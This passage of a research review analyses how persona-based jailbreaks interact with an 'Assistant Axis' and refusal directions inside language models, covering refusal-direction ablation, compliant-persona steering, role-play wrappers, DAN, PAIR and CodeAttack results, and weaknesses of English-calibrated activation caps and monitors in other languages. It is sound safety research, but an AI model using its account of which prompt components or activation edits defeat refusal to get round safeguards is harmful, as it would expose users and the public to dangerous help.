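Part of this core may have a more ordinary explanation. Both the assistant and a role-played character are replying to a user, while a story character is not. The messages were also emotional, and almost any friendly speaker would answer them with reassurance. It's harder to explain in these ways why a feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 98.9% of each character's answers, since playing a janitor or a dog doesn't call for it.

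All four characters were harmless, and the answers were only 50 tokens long. We don't know whether a model playing a propagandist or a fraudster would keep as much of the assistant persona. Vetter and colleagues found that assistant-identity features weakened after fine-tuning, which suggests that harmful characters might weaken the persona more, but fine-tuning may well affect those features more than a prompt does.

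### A two-part account

These findings fit the view that a jailbreak prompt both moves the model away from the default assistant persona and gives it another character to play. On this view, moving away from the assistant makes harmful answers possible, but whether the model gives them depends on the character. Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

There's good reason to think that steering a model away from the assistant, or leaving refusals out of its training, isn't enough to give it a harmful character. When Lu and colleagues steered models playing ordinary roles away from the assistant, the models invented childhoods or wrote mystical prose. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. They found that 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.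 It became broadly malicious only after they fine-tuned it on bad advice.

In persona-based jailbreaks, the prompt supplies the harmful character directly. The dataset Lu and colleagues used includes an embittered tutor for academic cheating and a conspiracy theorist for disinformation. These characters have little in common except that each is willing to help with one kind of harm. A single evil direction probably doesn't describe them all, and the tutor might hardly activate the toxic persona feature.

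It is less clear whether a model must be loosened from the assistant persona to take on a harmful character. Adding a harmful direction was enough to make ordinary models malicious, without a separate push away from the assistant. The harmful direction may have supplied that push itself, because such a direction can point partly towards the role-playing end of the axis, but these studies don't report the overlap. Capping, which holds models near the assistant, prevented about half of the harmful answers, which is some evidence that distance from the assistant matters in real jailbreaks. The other half may have come from harmful characters that are close to the assistant.

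Immersion doesn't seem to be enough to remove all of the assistant's safeguards either. Danilov and colleagues had another model hold twelve emotional conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, each ten turns long. Immersion rose to the level they normally saw in role-play, but in three of the conversations Llama kept repeating its safety refusals. The sample is tiny, and none of the conversations was a jailbreak.

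One way to test the account would be to remove the harmful character during a jailbreak without moving the model closer to the assistant. Let w be the direction of a harmful persona feature and v the Assistant Axis at the same layer, rescaled to length one. Subtracting w itself could also change the projection onto v. To avoid this, we first take out the part of w that lies along v:

u = w − ⟨w, v⟩v

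Then ⟨u, v⟩ = ⟨w, v⟩ − ⟨w, v⟩ = 0, so subtracting any multiple of u leaves the projection onto v at that layer unchanged. If harmful answers became rarer while the model kept playing a character, then which character it adopts would matter separately from how far it moves from the default assistant. If harmful answers continued at the same rate, either that distance would account for most of them or w would represent the wrong harmful character for those prompts. Gemma 3 27B would be convenient for this test because its harmful jailbreak persona feature is already public and extracting the axis requires only ordinary role-play answers.

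## How the persona shift relates to refusal

A jailbreak has to overcome refusal, which neither the Assistant Axis nor a direction for a harmful character measures directly. Researchers had found a separate direction for refusal before anyone extracted the axis. Comparing the refusal direction with the axis can help show whether a model stops refusing because it has left the assistant persona.

### The refusal direction

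Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions and rescaled it to length one to get the refusal direction, r. They then removed each activation's projection onto it:

h ← h − ⟨h, r⟩r

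With r removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r had the opposite effect and made them refuse harmless ones.

Representing refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates separate refusal directions for 11 categories of request. Two estimates for the same category typically had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, even though each used only 32 refused and 32 answered prompts. Estimates for different categories were less similar, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the differences between categories. Comparing the persona shift with a single refusal direction therefore means comparing it with an average of several directions.

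### Recognising harm without refusing

The contrast that Arditi and colleagues used mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the model refuses the harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), separated the two by including harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. Accepted harmful requests clustered with other harmful requests at the first position and with other accepted requests at the second. The model seems to encode harmfulness by the end of the instruction and refusal slightly later.

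To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harm direction, taken from the end of the instruction, changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence, because refusal steering might itself promote words like "No". When a reader raised this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing the words of a refusal.

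The refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. A jailbreak can therefore succeed even when the model internally represents the request as harmful.

How far apart harm and refusal are depends on how one measures them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harm and refusal directions had cosine similarities between 0.76 and 0.97 of the ceiling, so in most of the models tested they were close to a single direction. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest values, 0.76 and 0.78. Another study read the two signals at different tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and found that their similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell sharply in the late layers.

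### Two nearly perpendicular directions

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compares the refusal direction with the Assistant Axis in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It also extracts a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to answer everything fully with instructions to withhold information. The table gives the cosine similarities at layer 20.

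| Pair of directions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Assistant Axis and a random vector | −0.042 | +0.002 |

The refusal direction and the axis are within 7 degrees of a right angle in both models. This rules out the simplest explanation of why steering towards the assistant reduces harmful answers, that the two directions are the same. Moving an activation along the axis changes its projection onto the refusal direction by the distance moved times the cosine of the angle between them. A push of 10 units towards the assistant would lower Llama's refusal projection by 1.18 at that layer. This fits the earlier finding that steered models mostly redirected their answers instead of refusing.

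It also means a jailbreak can't cancel refusal just by moving the model away from the assistant persona at that layer. If anything, this movement would slightly raise the refusal projection.

Even if the assistant axis and the refusal direction are perpendicular, a model's projections onto them can change together. Suppose the axis is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0, 1). If a plain harmful request puts the model at (8, 6) and a jailbreak puts it at (3, 1), both projections fall by 5. One change can also cause the other. For example, a later layer's output along the refusal direction could depend on the model's position on the axis. A cosine compares directions at one layer, so it can't detect this dependence.

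The measurements also have weaknesses. Zhong and Li built their axis from 88 traits, where Lu and colleagues used 275 roles. Their axis had a similarity of about 0.52 to the first principal component, compared with at least 0.60 at every layer in the original models. Zhong and Li also took the axis from the model's answers and the refusal direction from the last token before an answer, and this mismatch could lower the cosine between the two. In Qwen, the cosine changes sign from layer to layer, ranging from −0.089 to +0.078, so there may be no consistent relationship. In Llama, it is negative at every reported layer from the fifth onwards.

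### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li then added the compliant persona vector at layer 20 while the models answered 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Some of this effect comes from how the vector was built. The instructions on the withholding side repeatedly tell the model to refuse, so the vector partly contrasts answering with refusing. It seems to represent how freely the model answers more than a character like the information broker. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is perhaps less negative than this would suggest.

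Zhong and Li counted 42.2% of the steered Llama's answers as harmful and 56.2% as "degenerate", a label for anything that is neither a refusal nor harmful. They describe such answers as typically incoherent or off-topic. However, the unsteered Qwen already had a degenerate rate of 25.9%, and an ordinary model is unlikely to produce nonsense that often. The steered models also answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently. Many "degenerate" answers may therefore be harmless replies that lack the stock phrases of a refusal, since the refusal detector searched only for those phrases.

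The harmful answers may also have been fairly mild. A judge that scored leaked harmful information from 0 to 3 gave the steered Llama an average of 0.61. The drop to 1.6% measures only the loss of refusals, not whether the model gave useful harmful help.

### Does persona act only in the late layers?

Zhong and Li argue that the model computes refusal as usual, and that persona then controls in the late layers whether the model expresses that refusal. Their main evidence comes from adding the persona vector at layer 20 and removing its direction at various layers.

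| Intervention | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, with its direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, with its direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, with its direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, with its direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
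| Added, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The most striking result, 96.8% at layer 20, is also the least informative. Let p be the persona direction rescaled to length one, and let s be the amount added. Removing the direction immediately afterwards gives

h + sp − ⟨h + sp, p⟩p = h − ⟨h, p⟩p

The added amount s has dropped out, so the model is in the same state as an unsteered model with its original persona component removed. The result shows that Llama can refuse without this component, but not where the persona vector had its effect. Removal at layer 18 was unlikely to help because it comes before the vector is added.

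Removing the added vector at layer 22, after two further layers have processed it, still brings Llama's refusals back to 85.9%, so most of the effect depends on the vector still being present after that layer. Removing it at layer 24 recovers only about half of the refusals, presumably because the vector has already changed other parts of the model's activations. The persona's influence on refusal seems to build up over several layers rather than act at a single point.

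We would expect a similar decline for almost any added vector that affects behaviour. More importantly, a vector added at layer 20 can't influence the layers before it. The experiment therefore shows that late layers can respond to the persona vector, but not whether earlier layers can too. Testing that would require adding the vector much earlier and removing it at different depths.

Zhong and Li give a second argument that persona acts after the refusal signal has formed. With the persona vector in place, Llama refused only 2.6% of the time when they added the refusal direction at layer 14, 42.8% when they added it at layer 22, and 65.5% when they added it at both 22 and 24. But the layer-14 answers look broken. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, flagged 98.1% of them as unsafe, yet their average score for leaked information was 0.01 out of 3.

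A result in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) suggests why. Amplifying a refusal direction taken from Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream made the model's output degenerate, while a direction taken from the attention output, before it joins the residual stream, worked properly. Zhong and Li took theirs from the residual stream. However, they first checked that adding it early could make the model refuse benign requests, so the broken text may instead come from combining it with the persona vector. In either case, broken text is weak evidence about the stage at which refusal fails.

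All the harmful requests in these experiments were plain, and the system prompt called the model a helpful assistant. Zhong and Li didn't test a jailbreak prompt or steer along the Assistant Axis. Their experiments show that one persona-like vector can suppress refusal, but not that role-play prompts suppress it in the same way.

### Harm and refusal during role-play

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, by Chowdhury, Chang and Li, uses four role-play "wrappers", each of which surrounds a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the reply. The personas are a threat analyst, a military intelligence colonel, a security tester and a historian. For every harmful request, the researchers also wrote a benign one with the same topic and form, so that comparing the two would mostly isolate the effect of harmfulness.

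The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 0% to 10.4% of wrapped ones, averaged over the wrappers. Part of the drop may come from a difference in system prompts. Except in Gemma, the plain requests came with a system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the wrapped ones didn't. Removing that instruction could itself loosen the assistant persona.

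Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for the benign requests from the mean for the harmful ones, once without the wrapper and once with it. If r′ is the plain difference and δ is the wrapped one, their score is

ρ = ⟨δ, r′⟩ / ⟨r′, r′⟩

A score of 1 means the wrapper leaves the difference along r′ at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains. For example, if r′ = (4, 3) and δ = (1, 2), the score is (4 + 6) / 25 = 0.4. The score is called harmfulness retention when measured over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when measured over the tokens that introduce the reply.

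The table gives both for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. The "reversed" columns cover requests the model refused when plain but not when wrapped. The last column covers those it refused both times.

| Model | Harmfulness retention, reversed | Refusal transfer, reversed | Refusal transfer, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
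| Gemma 2 9B | 0.802 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.746 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.756 | 0.067 | no such cases |

The models' activations still separate harmful from benign requests almost as strongly as before at the request, but most of that separation is gone just before the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. They also found it on a second benchmark, and the gap between reversed and retained refusals remained when they used a common reference direction and left out small groups. The difference between harmful and benign activations changes mostly in size. In Llama, it kept 99% of its original length at the request but only 29% at the start of the reply.

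Some of the contrast between the two positions is unavoidable because instructions placed after the request can't affect the activations on the request itself. Refusal transfer also doesn't work as a simple threshold. With the historian wrapper, Llama's reversed refusals scored 0.261, higher than the 0.152 for refusals that survived the military wrapper. What counts as a low score seems to depend on the prompt around the request.

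### The persona is only one ingredient

The persona, scenario and instructions in each wrapper can be separated, so Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination. They used the same system prompt policy throughout, which removes the earlier confound. The rates below are averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 on two benchmarks.

| Parts included | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
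| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Individually, the three parts of the wrapper add 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers. If these effects were additive, the rate with the full wrapper would be about 35%, but it is 80.2%. The persona has little effect by itself but adds 31.2 points when a scenario is already present, so testing it alone would understate its importance.

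The scenario and instructions produced harmful answers 65.8% of the time without any persona. Adding the persona raised this by 14.4 percentage points, but the judge marked many answers as borderline, and reclassifying them could turn this increase into a decrease. But these personas are all respectable professionals. Analyst is one of the roles at the assistant end of persona space in Gemma 2 27B, so a threat analyst may not take a model far from the assistant. A propagandist or a fraudster might have a larger effect.

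### Repairing the activations

To test whether the weakened signal matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added back what the wrapper had removed. They computed r′ − δ at the start of the reply and added a multiple of it at one layer, leaving the prompt unchanged. In the example above, the repair would be (3, 1). With the best settings, Llama again refused 100% of the requests that each of the four wrappers had stopped it from refusing. Gemma and Qwen2.5 also went back to refusing in most cases. In Qwen3, the repair raised the refusal rate by 99.2 points with the security-tester wrapper but by only 0.2 points with the military one.

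The researchers call this experiment exploratory because they built each repair from the same requests they tested it on and searched over many layers and strengths. The 100% rate shows that activations at this point can control refusal, but we shouldn't expect it to hold on new requests.

They did use separate requests for a later set of edits. Each edit shifts the activations towards what they would be without one part of the wrapper. When the wrapper had no persona, undoing the scenario this way cut harmful answers by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma. Undoing the persona in the full wrapper cut them by 3.7 and 16.1 points, and had almost no effect in the two Qwen models. The edits weren't selective either, since the scenario edits also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

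In Llama, the scenario's effect depended heavily on three attention heads (the parallel units of a layer's attention) at layer 15. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 points. For the instructions, the most influential site they tested was the MLP at layer 10. Both layers are well before layer 20, where Zhong and Li added their persona vector to the same model. So even if persona can suppress refusal late in the network, other parts of a role-play prompt seem to begin weakening refusal much earlier.

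### Three attacks, three patterns

Other jailbreaks leave different traces. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harm at the end of the request and refusal just before the reply for three kinds of attack. DAN prompts assign the model an unrestricted character, PAIR uses another model to reword the request repeatedly, and CodeAttack disguises the request as code. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks had the following effects:

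| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | stays high | suppressed |
| PAIR (rewording) | pushed below zero | stays active |
| CodeAttack (code) | suppressed | suppressed |

The persona attack matches the safety-relay pattern, and the model represents the code attack much like a benign prompt. PAIR is harder to explain because its prompts succeeded while the refusal signal was active, so a high projection onto the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. The three patterns are less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR both leave moderate to high signals for harm and refusal.

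The harm signal returned once the models began to answer. In both models, the signal was about as strong in answers to DAN and PAIR prompts as in answers to plain harmful requests, and weaker in answers to CodeAttack prompts. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. However, they took each group's value at the token where its signal peaked, so the recognition may be briefer than it appears in their plot.

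They then fine-tuned the models to activate the harm and refusal directions together. Across four attacks, Llama's average rate of harmful answers fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 15.7%, but more than doubled refusals of safe prompts with alarming wording, while the new method reduced them from 10.9% to 3.5%. This is good evidence that the link between the two directions matters. Under CodeAttack, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, as we'd expect if the harm direction is too weakly active for the link to trigger refusal. The four attacks didn't include DAN, so the method is still untested on persona jailbreaks.

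### How leaving the assistant could weaken refusal

A persona shift would produce the DAN pattern if the model refused only when it both recognised harm and was about to speak as the assistant. Suppose the strength of refusal is the product of these two signals. With harm at 1 and the assistant persona at 0.9, refusal is 0.9. If a role-play prompt lowers the persona to 0.2, refusal also falls to 0.2, although the model recognises the harm as clearly as before. The Assistant Axis and the refusal direction could still be perpendicular, because later layers would connect the two signals.

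Some indirect evidence supports this. In many models, the tokens between the request and the reply mark the start of the assistant's turn, and Zhao and colleagues observed that deleting them makes models refuse harmful requests much less often. We'd expect this if refusal depends on the assistant being the next speaker. However, a prompt without those tokens is also unlike anything in the model's training data, which might be enough to disrupt refusals. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* is also indirect evidence. It connected ordinary roles to a refusal-related direction, and that direction to the success of jailbreaks, but it didn't measure the Assistant Axis.

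Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, describe a more detailed way this could happen. They decomposed the activity of five models into features and looked for those the models need for refusal. Switching off a single such feature turned as many as 82.5% of the refusals they tested into harmful answers. When PAIR rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks, other active features suppressed the most important refusal features two to four times as strongly, and the activation of those refusal features fell by up to 80%. Strengthening the suppressing features also increased harmful answers when the prompt stayed the same.

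Features for a character or a story could suppress refusal in this way. The axis averages many such features, so its near-zero cosine with the refusal direction doesn't rule out strong connections between individual features. But PAIR rewords requests in many ways, and Swain and Dutta didn't show that persona features cause the suppression.

No study found so far follows the whole sequence in one model, from a role-play prompt, through movement along the Assistant Axis and a weaker refusal signal, to a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues measured the axis and harmful answers in three large models, but not the refusal direction. The safety-relay study and Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal under real attacks, but not the axis. Zhong and Li measured both directions but didn't test jailbreaks.

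Llama 3.1 8B would be the obvious model for testing how these results relate, because all three refusal studies used it. An experiment could record the model's position on the axis at the start of the reply for each combination of persona, scenario and instructions, then hold that position near the assistant end and measure refusal transfer again. If refusal transfer recovered, moving away from the assistant persona would be part of what weakens refusal. If harmful answers became rarer while refusal transfer stayed low, holding the position would be reducing harm through a different mechanism.

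## Results in other languages and models

Nearly all the evidence on the Assistant Axis comes from English conversations with a few open-weight models. But people talk to chatbots in many languages, and attackers can write jailbreaks in any of them. Many people also use larger models that reason before they answer.

### Thirty-one axes in one model

In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues published separate axes for 31 languages, all from Qwen3 32B. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, translate their role prompts and questions into 30 languages, then extracted each axis the same way they had in English. Because all the axes come from one model, they can be compared directly by cosine similarity.

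Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili (an angle of about 68 degrees) to 0.911 for Spanish (about 24 degrees). The mean similarity was 0.743.

Random variation between runs can't explain a gap that large. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, not far below the 0.969 for two English runs. Suppose each run finds the true axis plus some independent noise. The similarity between two runs in one language is then the square of the similarity between a single run and the true axis. If English and Swahili shared the same true axis, we'd expect a similarity of about

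√(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93

The observed 0.378 is far below that. Translation errors are harder to rule out because no native speakers checked the prompts and a repeated run uses the same translations.

The axes still seem to have related meanings. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to estimate which words each direction makes Qwen more likely to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies". At the role-playing end, a Chinese word for "eternal" ranked highly in 27 languages, which fits the mystical style of heavily steered models. But the method is noisy, and a German word for "erotic" also ranked highly at that end in 28 languages.

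### The link with web text

Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one. Yoo and colleagues measured the amount of text by each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of websites.

| Share of web pages | Languages besides English | Mean similarity to the English axis | Answers that fully played the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82.4% |
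| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 37.9% |

A language's share of web text correlated with its axis's similarity to the English axis (0.774) and with the axis's length (0.904). The length is the distance between the default assistant and the average role, so Qwen separates the two less clearly in languages with little web text.

One possible reason is that Qwen is worse at role-play in those languages, as the last column suggests. Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis with every answer, including those that didn't play the role, and the correlations hardly changed, so the filter didn't create the pattern by leaving fewer answers in some languages. Weaker role-play could still be the cause, since the unfiltered answers include all the failed attempts.

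How closely a language's vocabulary resembles that of English didn't explain the pattern. Models split rarer languages into more tokens, which explained some of the variation in similarity but not in length. The same trends appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B, where the correlation between web share and similarity was 0.482. Web share is only a proxy for training data, which Qwen's developer hasn't released.

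Refusal may carry over between languages better than persona does. Yoo and colleagues cite work by Xinpeng Wang and others, who found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages. However, a more recent study found that the English refusal signal was poorly preserved in four African languages.

### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest web shares in the set, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any language in the top group. Its similarity to the axes of the other 29 non-English languages averaged 0.509, while those 29 averaged 0.785 with each other. The Chinese axis was also the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English. Qwen therefore separates the assistant from other characters most strongly in Chinese, but along an unusual direction.

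Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules. Other researchers have found that Qwen3 models refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese, even when they have learned the facts. Yoo and colleagues also point out that the Jacobian lens links "adherence" to the assistant end of the Chinese axis, but this is thin evidence because two unrelated sexual words in other languages ranked above it. The lens linked the role-playing end to casual English words such as "really" and "guys", so the axis may partly reflect how Qwen mixes Chinese and English.

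### A jailbreak in nine languages

Yoo and colleagues then tested whether the differences between axes affect steering. They used a well-known jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot, paired with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They translated the jailbreak too, because Qwen often replied in English when the jailbreak was in English. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. Only answers that gave clear, useful help with the request counted as harmful assistance.

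Steering towards the assistant lowered the average rate of harmful assistance from 0.511 to 0.229, and steering away raised it slightly, to 0.577. This independently confirms the original steering result with a different jailbreak and a different judge. The 0.511 average includes Chinese, in which the unsteered Qwen gave no harmful assistance, so the rate in the other eight languages must have averaged about 0.57.

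The test also compared each language's own axis with the English axis. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than steering along the English axis, a small but statistically significant difference. For steering towards the assistant, the own-language axis did better by 1.8 points at the weakest setting, and the differences at stronger settings weren't statistically significant.

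The English axis therefore worked better in other languages than its similarity to their own axes would suggest. That similarity probably averages about 0.7 across the nine languages. If the effect were proportional to the part of the push that lies along a language's own axis, the English axis would lose about 30% of the 28-point reduction, or more than 8 points. No loss close to that size appeared. Perhaps the part of the axis that languages share is also the part that affects harmful answers.

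Yoo and colleagues also steered along a random direction, a control that the original experiments lacked. They plot the result but don't give a number or a statistical test, so it's hard to say how much of the reduction is specific to the axis.

### How far the jailbreak moved the model

The same experiment partly shows how far a successful persona-based jailbreak moves a model along the axis, a question raised earlier. Yoo and colleagues projected the unsteered harmful answers onto the English axis and measured their distance from each language's default state (the average activation of its default answers). The distance averaged 12.73 in the languages with the most web text, 10.59 in the middle group and 7.62 in the languages with the least.

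The English axis is 23.17 long, which is the distance from the default English assistant to the average English role. The jailbroken answers moved between a third and just over half that far. This probably understates the shift, because in most other languages the axis is shorter than in English and points in a somewhat different direction. The measurement also includes the harmful text itself, and there is no matching figure for failed jailbreaks.

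Yoo and colleagues think that jailbreaks work better in languages with little web text partly because the model has a shorter distance to move. But all distances between personas may be shorter in these languages, in which case any role-play would produce a smaller movement. Dividing the movement by the typical length of an activation in each language narrows the gap but doesn't remove it (0.080 in the top group and 0.057 in the bottom one). These figures come from only two and three languages, respectively, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly.

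### A cap calibrated on English

The differences between languages may matter more for activation capping, which raises any projection below a fixed floor. Yoo and colleagues compared each language's default state with the English floor at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues capped in Qwen. The English default state was above the floor, but the default states of all 30 other languages were below it and tended to be lowest in languages with little web text.

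Another language may shift every activation, whichever character is speaking, so a low projection in that language needn't mean that the model has left the assistant persona. Suppose the English assistant has a projection of 10, the average role has 4, and the cap's floor is 9. If another language lowers every projection by 4, its assistant is at 6 and its average role is at 0. The cap then raises both to 9, which removes the difference between them and puts them 3 above that language's normal assistant.

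In English, the cap mostly corrects departures from the assistant persona. In this example, it constantly overrides the model, even when someone asks for a recipe. The effect would be less extreme with real tokens, which vary around their average, but it would be greatest in the languages that models already handle worst.

Yoo and colleagues didn't run the cap in other languages, so we don't know how it would affect answers there. Since steering along the English axis worked in all nine languages taken together, an English cap would probably still prevent some harmful answers. The greater risk may be to the quality of ordinary answers, which Lu and colleagues tested only on standard benchmarks. A monitor that used the English floor to detect persona drift would similarly tend to flag normal conversations in other languages.

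The obvious remedy is a separate floor, and perhaps a separate axis, for each language. A company would then have to identify the language of each conversation and decide how to handle users who mix languages. Calibration would also be hardest in the languages with the least web text, where it matters most, because Qwen fully played the assigned role in only 38% of its answers in those languages.

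### Which models researchers have tested

All three models that Lu and colleagues studied are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Lu and colleagues also ran the models without step-by-step reasoning. They call for repeating the extraction on mixture-of-experts, reasoning and frontier models.

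No study found so far has done this for any of the three. Unpublished work may exist, particularly at companies that can measure their own models. Independent support for the original results is also uneven.

| Result from Lu and colleagues | Independent evidence found so far |
|---|---|
| Extraction of the axis | Yoo and colleagues, in the same three models, with some of the same roles and questions |
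| Fewer harmful answers after steering towards the assistant | Yoo and colleagues, in Qwen only, with one persona-based jailbreak |
| Drift without an attacker | Danilov and colleagues, in two small dense models, using SAE features |
| Link between position and harmful answers one turn later | None |
| About half as many harmful answers with capping | None |

The closest measurement found in a frontier model is in the April 2026 system card (testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic extracted directions for emotion concepts from the model's activations on synthetic stories, then measured them as the model answered questions about its own circumstances. These directions respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, so they can't show whether the model is still speaking as the assistant. The work does show that a developer can take this kind of measurement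 in a frontier model.

The closest work on reasoning is *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which extracts persona vectors for eight stages of problem solving, such as planning and checking. Steering with them improved accuracy in three models but substantially reduced it in one. These personas are ways of working on a problem, so the results provide little evidence about leaving the assistant persona. Extraction would also be more complicated in a reasoning model, because its private reasoning and final answer may be in different voices, and averaging activations over both could mix two personas.

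### Drift in 23 models

Behaviour is easier to compare across models because measuring it doesn't require access to their activations. *ContextEcho* tested all 23 of its models on one long, recorded coding session between a developer and Claude. At 12 points, the researchers gave each model the preceding part of the session and then asked an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length.

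In one example, after the filler the model said it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python. A judge scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session, and 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30.

Neither the developer nor reasoning ability predicted the size of the gap, which was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models weren't consistently more stable either. In tests added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

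The size of the measured drift depends heavily on the judge. In a larger study of 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges, so the judges disagreed even on whether the models drifted on average. They agreed more on which models drifted most. Also, most of the models were continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so some of the drift may be imitation of Claude's style.

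Drift also appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap shrank slightly over time. These results fit the view that recent text sets a model's persona better than the view that drift builds up slowly over thousands of steps.

The 23-model comparison did not measure activations or jailbreaks, and naming a favourite programming language does not make a model dangerous. A separate experiment tested the Assistant Axis in Qwen3 32B. After part of a coding session, the researchers steered the model towards the assistant, using strengths based on how far its projection on the axis had fallen. The projection recovered, but the score for how assistant-like the answers were fell slightly, by 0.24.

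This result is a problem for the idea that position on the axis controls how assistant-like a model is. It comes from only one experiment, at one layer and with four steering strengths including zero, and the researchers didn't check whether steering made the text less fluent. Still, it shows that a normal projection doesn't guarantee normal assistant behaviour.

### One persona under different attacks

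*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* examines whether a persona has the same effect on jailbreaks in different models. The researchers gave seven older open-weight models system prompts for five personality types, then tried three existing attacks on each. They had prepared the attacks without a persona and reused them unchanged. Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded under any persona.

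At least one persona raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The table shows two of the personas under LAA, an attack that refines a prompt using the probabilities a model assigns to its next words.

| Model | No persona | Conscientious | Extraverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 58% | 16% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 76% | 80% |
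| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 86% | 38% |

Each rate comes from 50 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. But the conscientious persona increased the number of successful requests on Llama 2 7B from one to 29. It had no effect on the larger Llama 2 model. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the success rate by only 4 points under PAIR, which rewords requests, and not at all under AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks.

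Conscientiousness is near the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' trait space, so we might have expected it to protect a model. A persona prompt puts a model at a particular position before the attack. If the same starting position leads to a rise of 56 points under one attack and none under another, that position alone can't determine the outcome. The attack may move the model further, or it may weaken refusal in a way that has little to do with persona.

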